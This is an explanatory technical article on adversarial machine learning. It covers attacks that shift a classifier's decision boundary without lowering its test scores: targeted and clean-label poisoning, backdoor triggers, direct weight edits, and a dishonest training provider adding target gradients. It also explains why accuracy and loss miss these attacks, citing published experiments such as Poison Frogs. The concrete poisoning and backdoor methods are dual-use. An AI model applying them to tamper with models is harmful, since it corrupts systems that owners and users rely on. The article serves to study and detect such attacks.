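# Attacks That Move a Model's Decision Boundary Without Lowering Its Test Scores

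## What a decision boundary is, and how moving it differs from poisoning and evasion

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "stop sign" or "speed limit" for a photograph. In machine learning, a training algorithm learns the rule for doing this from correctly labeled examples. It stores the result as a model, a mathematical function whose outputs depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its predicted class changes from one to another.

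An attacker who moves that boundary in the right place can change the model's answer on inputs they choose. The test scores hardly change if few of the owner's test inputs lie in the region the boundary moves across. Such attacks are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can exploit systems that learn from data. The field's best-known categories of attack are evasion, in which the attacker alters an input so that an unchanged model gets it wrong, and poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data. Moving the boundary overlaps with poisoning and is more loosely related to evasion.

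### A filter with two measurements

Suppose a spam filter measures only two things about an email: how many links it contains, and how many stock sales phrases such as "act now". Every email then has a place on a sheet of graph paper, with links along the bottom edge and phrases up the side. The filter computes one score for each class. Its spam score is three times the number of links plus four times the number of phrases, while its score for legitimate mail is always 24. The higher score decides the label, and a tie counts as spam. The two scores are equal wherever

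3 × links + 4 × phrases = 24,

which is a straight line from eight links and no phrases to no links and six phrases. That line is the decision boundary. Emails below it go to the inbox, and emails on or above it go to the spam folder. The weights are the 3, the 4 and the 24, and anyone who changes one of them moves the line.

The margin of an email is its distance from the nearest point where the label changes. Because the boundary here is straight, the margin equals the gap between the two scores divided by √(3² + 4²), which is 5. A short note with two links and two phrases has a spam score of 14 and a gap of 10, so its margin is 2. A shop's newsletter with five links and two phrases has a spam score of 23 and a gap of 1, so its margin is only 0.2. The filter labels both correctly, so they count equally toward its accuracy, but a much smaller shift in the boundary would change the newsletter's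 label.

Classifiers used in practice differ from this one mostly in scale. An image classifier may take in many thousands of pixel values, and its boundary is a curved surface in a space with too many dimensions to draw. No short formula gives the margin, so researchers have to search for the closest input that gets a different answer. But most such models still learn only the boundary, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks.

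Before the filter in the example can score an email, something has to turn the text into two counts. Here a person decided what to count. In a deep neural network, a model built from many layers of simple arithmetic units, the inner layers compute their own list of numbers to describe each input. This list is the input's latent representation. In *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) write the whole model as two functions in a row: Φ turns the input into its latent representation, and F turns the representation into a decision. Changing either function can move the boundary. In the spam filter, an attacker could change F by replacing the 24, or change Φ by adding a phrase to the list of phrases that the filter counts. In the paper, the attacker can change only F.

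### How the owner and the attacker keep score

Owners usually judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. An attacker cares about the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that receive the answer the attacker wants. Because the two rates are measured on different sets of inputs, clean accuracy can stay at 98 percent while the attack success rate rises from zero to 100 percent.

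If someone replaces the 24 in the filter with 22.5, the only emails whose label changes are those with a spam score of exactly 23, because links and phrases come in whole numbers. Only five links with two phrases, or one link with five phrases, produce that score. If four of the 1,000 emails in the test set have one of those combinations, the old and new filters give different answers on 0.4 percent of the inputs, which is their disagreement rate. Clean accuracy can therefore move by at most 0.4 percentage points. But the shop's newsletter now goes to the spam folder, and if the attacker wanted only that newsletter blocked, the attack success rate is 100 percent. One target is too few to judge a method by, so a more informative experiment repeats the attack against many targets and reports the share of successes.

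Nobody had to alter the newsletter for this to work. Other attacks depend on a trigger, which is an input or an added pattern that brings out planted behaviour. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. An attacker might give the spam filter a backdoor by adding a rule that raises the score for legitimate mail by 1,000 whenever an email contains the word "heliotrope". Ordinary mail almost never contains that word, so clean accuracy stays the same, and any spam that includes it reaches the inbox. Vassilev and colleagues give a visual example in their glossary, a square of white pixels that makes a model return the attacker's label. They add that the trigger must be rare in normal use for the backdoor to stay hidden. Geometrically, a backdoor moves the boundary in a part of the input space where ordinary inputs hardly ever fall.

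Most writers on backdoors use "trigger" to mean a pattern that the attacker can add to any input. But Tyukin and colleagues use it for one particular, complete input on which the altered model gives the output the attacker wants.

### Where the attacker acts, and what changes

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference between evasion and poisoning in four panels. The first shows an unaltered classifier that labels a target input correctly. In the evasion panel, the attacker modifies the target so that it crosses the boundary, which stays where it was. In the poisoning panel, the attacker leaves the target unchanged and adds correctly labelled examples to the training data, which moves the learned boundary toward the target. The final panel shows the poisoned model in use, with the target on the wrong side of the boundary and the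 other inputs still on the right side.

In the spam filter, a spammer's message with four links and four phrases has a spam score of 28. If the spammer deletes one link and one phrase, the score falls to 21 and the message gets through. This is evasion, because the line has not moved and the next message with four of each still goes to the spam folder. An evader has to repeat the work for each new message, but needs no access to the filter's internals and often very little skill. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers found 100 samples in which someone had tried to fool the detector, by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by mathematical methods.

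Evasion is no use to an attacker who does not control the input. Suciu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The attacker cannot edit the app, so they have to move the boundary until the app falls on the malware side. A rival of the shop in the spam example is in the same position. The rival could send out spam that closely resembles the newsletter, wait for the filter's staff to correctly label it as spam, and count on the next round of training to lower the boundary. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning because every label is right. A rival with an accomplice among the filter's engineers could instead have the 24 changed to 22.5. Both methods send the newsletter to the spam folder, the first by changing the training data and the second by changing the finished model.

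Moving a boundary also tends to cause errors on inputs the attacker wasn't targeting. In the filter, these are the emails with one link and five phrases. Suciu and colleagues call such errors collateral damage and treat limiting them as the attacker's second goal, alongside getting the wrong answer on the target. They measure the damage with a Performance Drop Ratio, the performance of the poisoned classifier divided by that of the clean one, so a fall in accuracy from 98 to 97 percent gives about 0.99. They use a ratio because, they argue, the attacker must keep the drop smaller when the classifier makes few errors. But when performance is measured as accuracy, a fixed ratio allows a larger drop for a more accurate classifier. At a ratio of 0.98, a classifier with 99 percent accuracy may lose almost two percentage points, while one with 80 percent accuracy may lose only 1.6. The ratio is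 still a workable summary of how much the owner is likely to notice.

A boundary shift can also make evasion easier. An input's margin sets the smallest alteration that will move it across the boundary, and an attacker who can only submit queries and see the labels can still find that alteration by searching along the boundary. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Moving the boundary closer to ordinary inputs reduces the alteration needed for evasion, so a boundary shift can do damage without causing any errors on unaltered inputs.

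### An effect with no class of its own

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For models that predict labels, the attacker's goal can be to break down availability (making the system useless to everyone), violate integrity (making it produce the outputs the attacker wants) or compromise privacy. Their index lists evasion, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, model poisoning and some variants of these under integrity, but it has no entry for boundary shifts. NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on November 9, 2026, and is accepting comments until December 18. The draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems, which take actions as well as produce answers.

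The absence is reasonable, because "boundary shift" describes an effect. Almost any change to the training data or the weights moves the boundary, including routine retraining on fresh data with no attacker involved. The phrase becomes useful when restricted to changes that alter the model's answers on some inputs but leave its test scores about the same. Successful targeted poisoning attacks and backdoors then count as boundary shifts. A poisoning attack that wrecks the model also moves the boundary, but it does not count because it lowers the test scores.

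Whether every malicious boundary shift counts as poisoning depends on whose definition you use. Vassilev and colleagues use the word broadly, to include both data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, and model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters. Their definitions are not entirely consistent, because they describe poisoning in general as an attack during the training stage but model poisoning as an attempt to "directly modify the trained ML model", which an attacker could do long after training has ended.

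Tyukin and colleagues separate these attacks more strictly. They compare three kinds: attacks that alter the input, attacks that plant triggers in the training data, and their own "stealth attacks", which edit a finished model so that its answer changes on a chosen input. They give two reasons for distinguishing stealth attacks from data poisoning. The first is that stealth attacks are more precise. A data poisoner succeeds if the model's performance stays within some tolerance of what the user expects, whereas a stealth attack can, with high probability, keep the change in outputs on a validation set the attacker has never seen arbitrarily small, or even at zero. The second is that stealth attacks need no retraining. Retraining is the better criterion, because precision is a matter of degree and a careful poisoner could also leave the model's test scores unchanged.

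The strict usage is useful for finding evidence. Checking every training example won't reveal an attack that changed the weights after training. If the data was poisoned from the start, the model in use will match the file that came out of training, so comparing the two won't reveal the attack. Anyone deciding which records to keep therefore needs to distinguish the two cases.

The broad usage suits someone who is listing threats to a system and cares mainly about the effects an attacker could cause. It also better accommodates attacks that are hard to classify. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. A malicious participant's update both contributes to training and directly alters the weights. TrojNN, an attack that Vassilev and colleagues classify as model poisoning, is hard to place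 for a different reason. Its attacker starts with a finished network, reverse-engineers a suitable trigger, and then retrains the network on outside data that contains the trigger. Because it involves retraining, TrojNN is not one of the stealth attacks of Tyukin and colleagues, even though the attacker never touches the owner's training data.

### Ruining a model and choosing its answers

Early poisoning attacks in computer security were mostly attempts at sabotage. Vassilev and colleagues describe one against spam filters in which the attacker put long runs of words from legitimate email into spam. A filter trained on those messages learned to treat the words as signs of spam and blocked so much legitimate email that it was not worth using. They call this kind of attack availability poisoning. It degrades the model on all kinds of inputs, so an owner can usually detect it by watching for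 large drops in standard measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of flagged emails that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter flags).

Targeted poisoning changes the answer on a small number of chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning changes it on inputs that contain the trigger. Neither necessarily has a visible effect on an ordinary test set, and Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". Subpopulation poisoning falls between sabotage and changing chosen answers. It targets every input that shares certain features, such as all newsletters from small shops, and the number of poisoned examples it needs is proportional to the size of the group. Whether the owner notices depends on how much of the test set the group makes up. If it is one email in a hundred, the filter could misclassify all of them and lose only one percentage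 point of accuracy.

Documented attacks include both kinds of aim. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016, after less than 24 hours of contact with Twitter users had spoiled its behaviour for everyone. At around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter to let their later messages through. Attackers also targeted VirusTotal, a service that pools judgements about suspicious files. They submitted slightly different samples of one family of ransomware, software that locks files for payment, so that the service would misclassify that family. In all of these cases, according to Vassilev and colleagues, the attackers relied on the developers to keep updating the model with new data after its release. Attackers cannot do this to a model that its owner trains once on data from a closed source, though someone may still have access to its weights.

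### Access and traces

What an attacker can do to a boundary depends first on access. Tyukin and colleagues describe a disgruntled member of the development team, or someone with an IT role where the system runs, who can change the weights directly. They also point to cases where models pass between parties: public repositories of trained networks, projects that build on an existing model, and cloud companies that train models for clients. Vassilev and colleagues add control of the source code. An attacker who alters a training library can plant a backdoor in a model even if its owner supplied clean data. An attacker can also target the computer's memory. In a Rowhammer attack, an ordinary program running on the same machine as the model, without special privileges, uses electrical disturbance between neighbouring memory cells to cause errors in them. Vassilev and colleagues discuss Rowhammer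 as a means of stealing a model, but an error in a cell that holds a weight can also change the weight.

Attackers often have only partial access. Suciu and colleagues describe an attacker by which input features they know about, what they know about the learning algorithm, which training examples they have seen, and which features they can modify. The last of these limits how far poisoned examples can move a boundary. For example, a rival who can add links to an email but can't change its sales phrases can't reach some parts of the graph paper, however many emails they send.

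The routes differ just as much in the traces they leave. Some can be detected only by comparing the model with a trusted copy, a version known to be unaltered.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion (the boundary stays still) | Control of the input at the time of use, sometimes with the ability to query the model | An altered input and an unchanged model |
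| Training data | A way to add or change training examples, with or without control of their labels | The altered examples, if the owner kept the data, and the weights learned from them |
| Training code | Control of the code or of a library it uses | Altered code beside a clean data set |
| Direct edit of weights | Permission to write to the finished model | A model file that no longer matches a trusted copy, and clean training data |
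| Memory fault | A program running on the same machine as the model | Changed weights in working memory, while the stored file stays intact |
| Model reuse | The chance to supply a model on which others build | Changed weights in the supplied model, and possibly in models built from it; the new owner may have no trusted copy |

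## Why accuracy can stay the same when decisions change

Two models can have the same accuracy on a test set and still make different decisions, because accuracy measures only how many answers are right. A retrained model may fix some of the old model's errors and make an equal number of new ones. The changed decisions may also fall on inputs that are rare or missing in the test set. An owner who retrains a model, or gets one back from a contractor, often has no list of what changed. The usual check is to compare the new model's accuracy with the old one's on the old test set, which can miss these changes.

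### Gains and losses cancel

Suppose an old model and a new one answer the same N test inputs. Call an answer "broken" if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong, "fixed" if the reverse happened, and "switched" if both models are wrong but in different ways. The new model's right answers are the old model's, minus the broken ones, plus the fixed ones. It follows that

change in accuracy = (fixed − broken) / N

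disagreement rate = (fixed + broken + switched) / N.

If an attack breaks 2 percent of a model's answers and fixes another 2 percent, accuracy stays the same, but the original and altered models disagree on at least 4 percent of the inputs. With only two classes the figure is exactly 4 percent, because two wrong answers to the same input must match. With more classes, the models can also give different wrong answers to the same input, which can add many more disagreements. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) compares a language model's answers to 128 multiple-choice questions partway through its computation with its final answers. Of these answers, 24 went from wrong to right, 7 from right to wrong, and 30 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy rose by 17 questions, or 13.3 percentage points, while 61 answers changed, almost half of the total.

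The rate at which two models disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. Two models with 93 percent accuracy can differ on at most 14 percent of the test set. High accuracy therefore limits how much decisions can change on inputs like those in the test set, but not on other kinds of inputs.

When a model's decisions change, the newly wrong and newly right answers often nearly cancel out. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after compression, which reduces the resources needed to run a model, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits. Across six compression schemes and seven tasks, accuracy moved by no more than 2 percentage points, yet up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped between right and wrong. One would expect far more answers to become wrong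 than right, because only one option in a four-option question is correct.

According to Dutta and colleagues, accuracy can stay the same because models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers. They measured the gap between the probabilities that a model assigned to its first and second choices. For one version of Llama 2 on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the average gap was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes a larger share of the wrong answers. After compression to four bits, 5.0 percent of that model's right answers changed, compared with 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. Some of the changed wrong answers become right, which roughly makes up for the right answers lost.

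Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same pattern in public test records. Of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, 145 showed identical accuracy, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proposes measuring such differences with "correctness agreement", the share of questions that both models get right. Subtracting this from the original model's accuracy gives the share of questions that only the original gets right.

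These models were not under attack, and compression nudges the boundary in no particular direction. Felicio (2026) found in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that, for answers close to the boundary, about half of the shifts went toward it and half away. An attacker who disturbs a model crudely may also leave its accuracy about the same without trying to. An attacker who wants to change a single answer doesn't need this effect, because one answer hardly affects accuracy.

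### Test sets miss small regions

Let p be the share of ordinary inputs that fall in the region where an attack has changed the model's answers. The probability that n randomly drawn test inputs all fall outside this region is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If p is 0.0001, or one input in 10,000, a test set of 10,000 examples has about a 37 percent chance of including no inputs from the region. The owner needs about 3/p examples, or 30,000, for a 95 percent chance of including at least one, because (1 − p)ⁿ must fall to 0.05. When the attack concerns one particular image or email, p is effectively zero, and no random test set of realistic size will contain that input.

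Even if an attack breaks a test answer, the drop in accuracy can be too small to detect. One broken answer in 10,000 lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n examples is √(a(1 − a)/n), which is about 0.25 points for 93 percent accuracy and 10,000 examples, or 25 times the drop. An owner who drew a fresh test set before and after the attack would need about 52 million examples in each for a true drop of 0.01 points to exceed twice the standard error of the difference.

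Testing both models on the same test set helps a great deal, because it removes score differences caused by drawing different test inputs. If nothing else about the model has changed, as can be the case when someone edits a finished model, one answer that goes from right to wrong is enough to alert the owner, provided the owner compares individual answers and not just totals. One such answer is not enough after retraining, which changes many answers at once.

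Singh calculates how many test items an owner needs to show that two models' accuracies differ by less than a tolerance m, when exactly one of the models is right on a share d of the items. At the usual statistical standards, the number is about 6.2 × d/m². In one example, two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems, although 9.1 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5 percent went from wrong to right. Showing that their accuracies differ by less than 2 points would take 2,730 problems, and a tolerance of 0.01 points would take about 109 million. Passing such a test would still only show that about as many answers were fixed as broken.

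### Forty-eight relabelled trucks

An attack can also go unnoticed when the test set includes the affected inputs, if those inputs are rare enough. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from intersections in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4 percent of the recordings and trucks 2.7 percent. The attacker relabels some of the training recordings of trucks as "car" without changing the audio. With 48 labels changed, the network classified 95.7 percent of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs, compared with almost none without the attack. Overall accuracy was 87.6 percent in both cases.

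Dahme explains that if a class makes up a share β of the data, misclassifying every member of it lowers accuracy by at most β, whatever the model or method of attack. For trucks, this limit is 2.7 percentage points. Dahme concludes that attacks on rare classes are "provably invisible" to anyone who monitors only overall accuracy.

The bound is correct for errors on the targeted class if β is that class's share of the test set. It does not cover errors on other classes, and mislabelled trucks can also shift the boundary between, say, cars and buses. The paper's results suggest that this happened. When the attacker changed 192 labels, the success rate was still 95.7 percent, but accuracy fell to 86.4 percent, so the additional errors must have been mostly on vehicles other than trucks.

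An attack that can lower accuracy by at most 2.7 points can still be noticed. One of the reported success rates, 94.87 percent, equals 37 out of 39, which suggests that the test set held 39 trucks, or 15 percent of all those recorded. If it held the same share of every class, it had about 1,440 recordings. Misclassifying 37 more trucks would then lower accuracy by 2.6 points, three times the standard error, and an owner who used the same test set before and after the attack would have good reason to investigate.

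So the attack should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy did not change. The identity above allows two explanations. The clean network may already have misclassified most trucks as something other than cars, so calling them cars would barely lower accuracy. Or the poisoned network may have corrected about as many other answers as it broke. Training that favours "car" could do this by correcting cars that the clean network had misclassified, and cars are so common that correcting 3 percent of them would be enough. The paper does not report the class-by-class accuracies that would settle the matter.

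A program that always answered "car" would score about 84.4 percent, so the clean network's 87.6 percent was already a weak result. The training set had only about 182 trucks, yet the largest attack supposedly changed the labels of 192. In the smallest attack, nearly three times as many trucks kept their correct label (134) as lost it, so it is surprising that the network almost stopped recognising trucks. Dahme attributes this to the small size of the class and notes that larger or more regularised networks may behave differently. The experiment illustrates how a network can fail on a rare class unnoticed, but the exact numbers need replication.

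The owner could have caught this attack by computing accuracy separately for each class, because at most 4.3 percent of trucks still got the right label. Dahme makes the same point but adds that per-class accuracy would not reveal a second version of the attack, a backdoor in which the poisoned recordings also carry a small white square in the image of their sound frequencies. In that experiment, however, the network labeled 94.87 percent of trucks as cars whether or not the square was present, so per-class accuracy would have exposed this attack too. It would miss only a backdoor that lets the network label trucks correctly when the square is absent.

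### Ten chosen targets in one training run

Per-class accuracy is little help against an attack on individual inputs. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, consider a company that pays an outside provider to train a model. At each training step the provider computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights so as to reduce the error on the current batch of examples. A dishonest provider can add a second gradient, computed from a target input paired with the wrong answer:

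altered gradient = normal gradient + λ × target gradient.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the attack. The normal gradient keeps improving the model on its real task, while the added gradient gradually moves the boundary past the target.

To test whether benchmarks would reveal such an attack, Su and colleagues trained an image classifier (ResNet-152) and a language model (Qwen3-4B) for 10,000 steps each, once with the attack and once without it. The attacker chose ten targets and interfered with training for 100 steps per target. All ten attacks succeeded on both models.

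| Model and measure | Honest training | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, accuracy | 93.140% | 93.060% |
| ResNet-152, right answer among the top five | 99.790% | 99.790% |
| ResNet-152, average loss | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-4B, accuracy per token (word or part of a word) | 91.334% | 91.358% |
| Qwen3-4B, whole sequences matched | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The image classifier's accuracy fell by 0.08 percentage points, a net loss of eight images in a test set of 10,000 and about a third of the standard error. The language model's accuracy per token rose by 0.024 percentage points. An owner who saw only these numbers would have no reason to reject either model. But with only one run without the attack for comparison, nobody can tell how much of each small difference the attack caused. The paper also doesn't report how many individual answers changed, so many more than eight of the image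 classifier's answers may have changed.

In a companion experiment, Su and colleagues picked the 100 correctly classified inputs with the smallest gap between the first and second choices. These answers are the most likely to change by accident, but none changed when their verification method restricted the attacker to a very small value of λ. The unrestricted attack changed 86 percent of them for Qwen3-4B and all of them for ResNet-152, which shows that the attack caused the changes. How well it would work on targets far from the boundary is still unknown.

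### How much honest retraining changes

Two training runs produce different decision boundaries even when no one has tampered with them, because the weights usually start from random values, the examples arrive in random order, and the data set changes slightly between versions. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains that researchers call the resulting disagreement "predictive multiplicity" or, in industry, "churn".

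In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues compared the decision boundaries of separately trained networks. They picked three images at random, took the plane through them in the space of all possible images, and had two of the networks classify 2,500 points on that plane. They repeated this for 500 sets of three images and calculated how often the networks agreed. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 95.30 percent test accuracy, the networks agreed on 83.74 percent of the points. Wider networks agreed more often, and the choice of training algorithm also affected agreement.

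At 95.30 percent accuracy, two networks can disagree on at most 9.4 percent of test images, but they disagreed on about 16 percent of the points between images. The boundary varies more from run to run where the test set has no examples, which is where an attacker would want to move it.

Later studies counted how many answers on test inputs changed between runs. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained the language model RoBERTa-large five times on each of several tasks, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in a run. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks to predict properties of chemical compounds, drawing a new random sample of the training data each time. In the table, the spread in accuracy is the standard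 deviation across runs for the language tasks and the average difference between two runs for the chemistry tasks. The last column gives the upper limit derived earlier, twice the average error rate.

| Task | Average accuracy | Spread in accuracy | Answers that differ between two runs | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? (Zhou and colleagues) | 92.0% | 0.07 points | 4.0% | 16.0% |
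| Yes-or-no reading questions (Zhou and colleagues) | 85.1% | 0.24 points | 5.2% | 29.9% |
| Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? (Zhou and colleagues) | 68.4% | 2.83 points | 20.9% | 63.2% |
| Does a drug enter the brain? (Prastalo and Jablonka) | 86.7% | 1.7 points | 8.0% | 26.6% |
| Does a molecule block the enzyme BACE? (Prastalo and Jablonka) | 77.9% | 1.8 points | 16.1% | 44.2% |
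| Does a porous material withstand heat? (Prastalo and Jablonka) | 71.8% | 1.5 points | 21.8% | 56.4% |

In every row, the share of answers that changed was much larger than the spread in accuracy. The chemistry data sets have only 304 to 4,658 training examples, so their figures are probably higher than they would be for a model trained on plenty of data. But even on the question-matching task, where accuracy varied by less than a tenth of a point, one answer in 25 depended on the random seed.

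Real updates change more than the seed. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) updated image classifiers and added new classes at the same time. In one update, the error rate on the original classes fell from 25.55 to 22.32 percent. But on 6.14 percent of the images in those classes, the new model was wrong where the old model had been right. By the accuracy identity, it must also have corrected the old model's errors on about 9.4 percent.

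This variation makes tampering with training harder to detect. If a legitimate update changes 500 answers in a test set of 10,000, ten more will not stand out, and a disagreement rate of 5 percent is not evidence of an attack. Tampering is easier to detect on some inputs than on others, because legitimate changes tend to fall on the same unstable examples. Prastalo and Jablonka found that a single additional retraining was enough to rank the test examples by instability, and that the top 30 percent of the ranking contained between 58 and 100 percent of the changes, depending on the data set. A changed answer therefore deserves a closer look if legitimate runs always agree on that input. The variation does not hide edits to the weights of a finished model, because an unaltered copy run in the same way should give the same answers.

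### What other scores can reveal

Accuracy doesn't measure how sure a model is, but loss, the quantity minimized in training, does. For a classifier, loss is usually the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. If an attack lowers q from 0.99 to 0.90 on every test input, accuracy doesn't change, but the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.105. Loss can therefore reveal a general drop in confidence when accuracy stays the same. It is much less useful for finding isolated changes. If the model assigns a probability of only 0.0001 to the right answer on one input, that input adds 9.2 to the sum but raises the average over 10,000 inputs by less than 0.001.

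Changes in probabilities can also cancel out in an average. Dutta and colleagues note that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on a text, can stay the same when higher probabilities for some words make up for lower ones elsewhere. They recommend comparing the two models' full sets of probabilities word by word. Felicio tested such comparisons on 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 language models. One measure, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each possible next word. Averaged over a text, it was close to the share of words on which the models' first choices differed, with a typical ratio of 1.05. Unlike accuracy, total variation therefore shows roughly how many decisions have changed, but it requires a second model for comparison and doesn't identify which changes someone intended.

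Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its success rate. In a well-calibrated model, about 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are right. A poisoned model that is confidently wrong on a whole group of inputs may be measurably overconfident, but an attack on only a few targets changes calibration too little to notice. Among 5,000 answers given with 99 percent confidence, about 50 should be wrong, and ten more errors would lower the success rate only from 99.0 to 98.8 percent. Calibration can also stay the same when many answers change, as long as the answers that became right and those that became wrong have similar confidence.

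Per-class accuracy reveals the damage when it is concentrated in particular classes, as it was with the trucks. An owner can also score smaller groups, such as trucks recorded at night, but has to think of the right group in advance, and small groups give noisy scores. With 39 examples and a true accuracy of 90 percent, the standard error is almost 5 points, so a collapse in accuracy is easy to see but a loss of a few points is not. Backdoors and attacks on single targets remain hidden however the owner groups the data.

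None of these scores measures an input's margin. A model can be very confident about an image and still change its answer after a tiny alteration. To detect a boundary that has moved closer to ordinary inputs, the owner has to measure accuracy under attack. This is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right after someone has searched for small alterations that would fool it. A stricter measure, certified robustness, counts only the inputs for which a program can prove that no alteration below a given size changes the answer. Both measures cover only the sizes and kinds of alteration considered, so neither detects a trigger outside that range.

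Such measures also vary a lot without any tampering. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For 100 test images per network, they tried to prove that no change of up to 0.007 in each pixel would alter the answer. They succeeded for 54.3 percent of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Some proofs may have failed because of the five-minute limit on each one rather than a nearby boundary. Even so, an owner whose retrained model scores 30 points lower than its predecessor on such a test can't conclude that somebody attacked it without knowing how much untampered versions of that model differ.

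## Moving the boundary with a few training examples

An attacker who can add only a few examples to a training set of thousands needs each one to have a large effect on the boundary. An example's effect depends mainly on how badly the model currently fits it and how strongly the other examples constrain the boundary.

### How hard one example pulls

Suppose the spam filter from the first section learns its weights by logistic regression, a standard method that turns scores into probabilities. If an email's spam score exceeds its legitimate score by s, the filter assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to spam. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each example's label. The adjustment for an example is its features multiplied by the probability the filter still assigns to the other label. This probability is the example's pull.

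| Email | Label in the training data | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| Short note, 10 points below the boundary | Legitimate | 0.00005 |
| Newsletter, 1 point below the boundary | Legitimate | 0.27 |
| Newsletter, 1 point below the boundary | Spam | 0.73 |
| Short note, 10 points below the boundary | Spam | 0.99995 |

When both are labelled correctly, the newsletter pulls almost 6,000 times as hard as the note, because the filter has almost nothing left to learn from the note. When both are mislabelled, the note pulls harder. Being close to the boundary therefore increases the pull of a correctly labelled example but reduces the pull of a mislabelled one.

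When training ends, the pulls balance. A new example upsets the balance, and the boundary moves until the other examples pull back hard enough to restore it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight. For logistic regression, their formula implies that

change in the target's score ∝ y × pull × (tᵀH⁻¹x),

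where x and t are the features of the example and the target, and y is +1 if the example's label is spam and −1 if it is legitimate. H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how sharply the total loss curves upward when the weights move in each direction. An example with spam probability p contributes to H in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.20 for the newsletter and 0.00005 for the note. Koh and Liang describe this term as the "resistance" of the other training points. It is low in directions where the examples hardly vary, or where few of them lie near the boundary. So there are two separate effects: a correctly labelled example near the boundary pulls harder than a typical one, and the boundary is easier to move where it has few examples beside it.

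Koh and Liang tested the idea on a classifier that told dogs from fish. They trained only its last layer, using 1,800 photographs, and froze the rest. They then attacked each of 591 test photographs separately. Imperceptibly altering one training photograph changed the classifier's answer on 335 of them (57 percent). Altering two raised the rate to 77 percent, and altering ten changed the answer on all but one. Ambiguous training photographs worked well as poisons, including one that showed both a dog and a fish, which was the training example on which the model was least confident.

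The formula assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which deep networks do not have. In a small network that broke this assumption, the predicted effects still correlated at 0.86 with the effects of actual retraining. But the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites later work arguing that such estimates fail to capture how training and test examples depend on each other in deep networks.

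### A dog that the network sees as a fish

An attacker need not look for an ambiguous example, because it is possible to make one. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start with a target t, such as a photograph of a fish, and a base image b, such as a photograph of a dog. They then search for a poison image

p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

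where f(x) is the image's latent representation in the second-to-last layer. The first term moves the poison's latent representation toward the target's. The second keeps the poison looking like the base image, and β sets the balance between them. A person who sees the result will correctly label it "dog", but the network places it beside a fish. The poison therefore pulls about as hard as the short note labelled as spam. When training moves the boundary to put the poison on the dog side, the target beside it usually ends up there too. The attacker needs to know the network that computes f, but not the training data, and has no need to control the labels.

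Shafahi and colleagues used the same dog-and-fish task and again retrained only the last layer. All 1,099 of their attacks succeeded, each with a single poisoned image. Accuracy on clean images started at 99.5 percent and fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at most. The boundary in the latent space rotated by 23 degrees on average. It could rotate this far with so little loss of accuracy because the layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, which left many directions in which the boundary could turn without misclassifying ordinary photographs. They note that a 100 percent success rate is not generally possible unless the weights outnumber the training examples.

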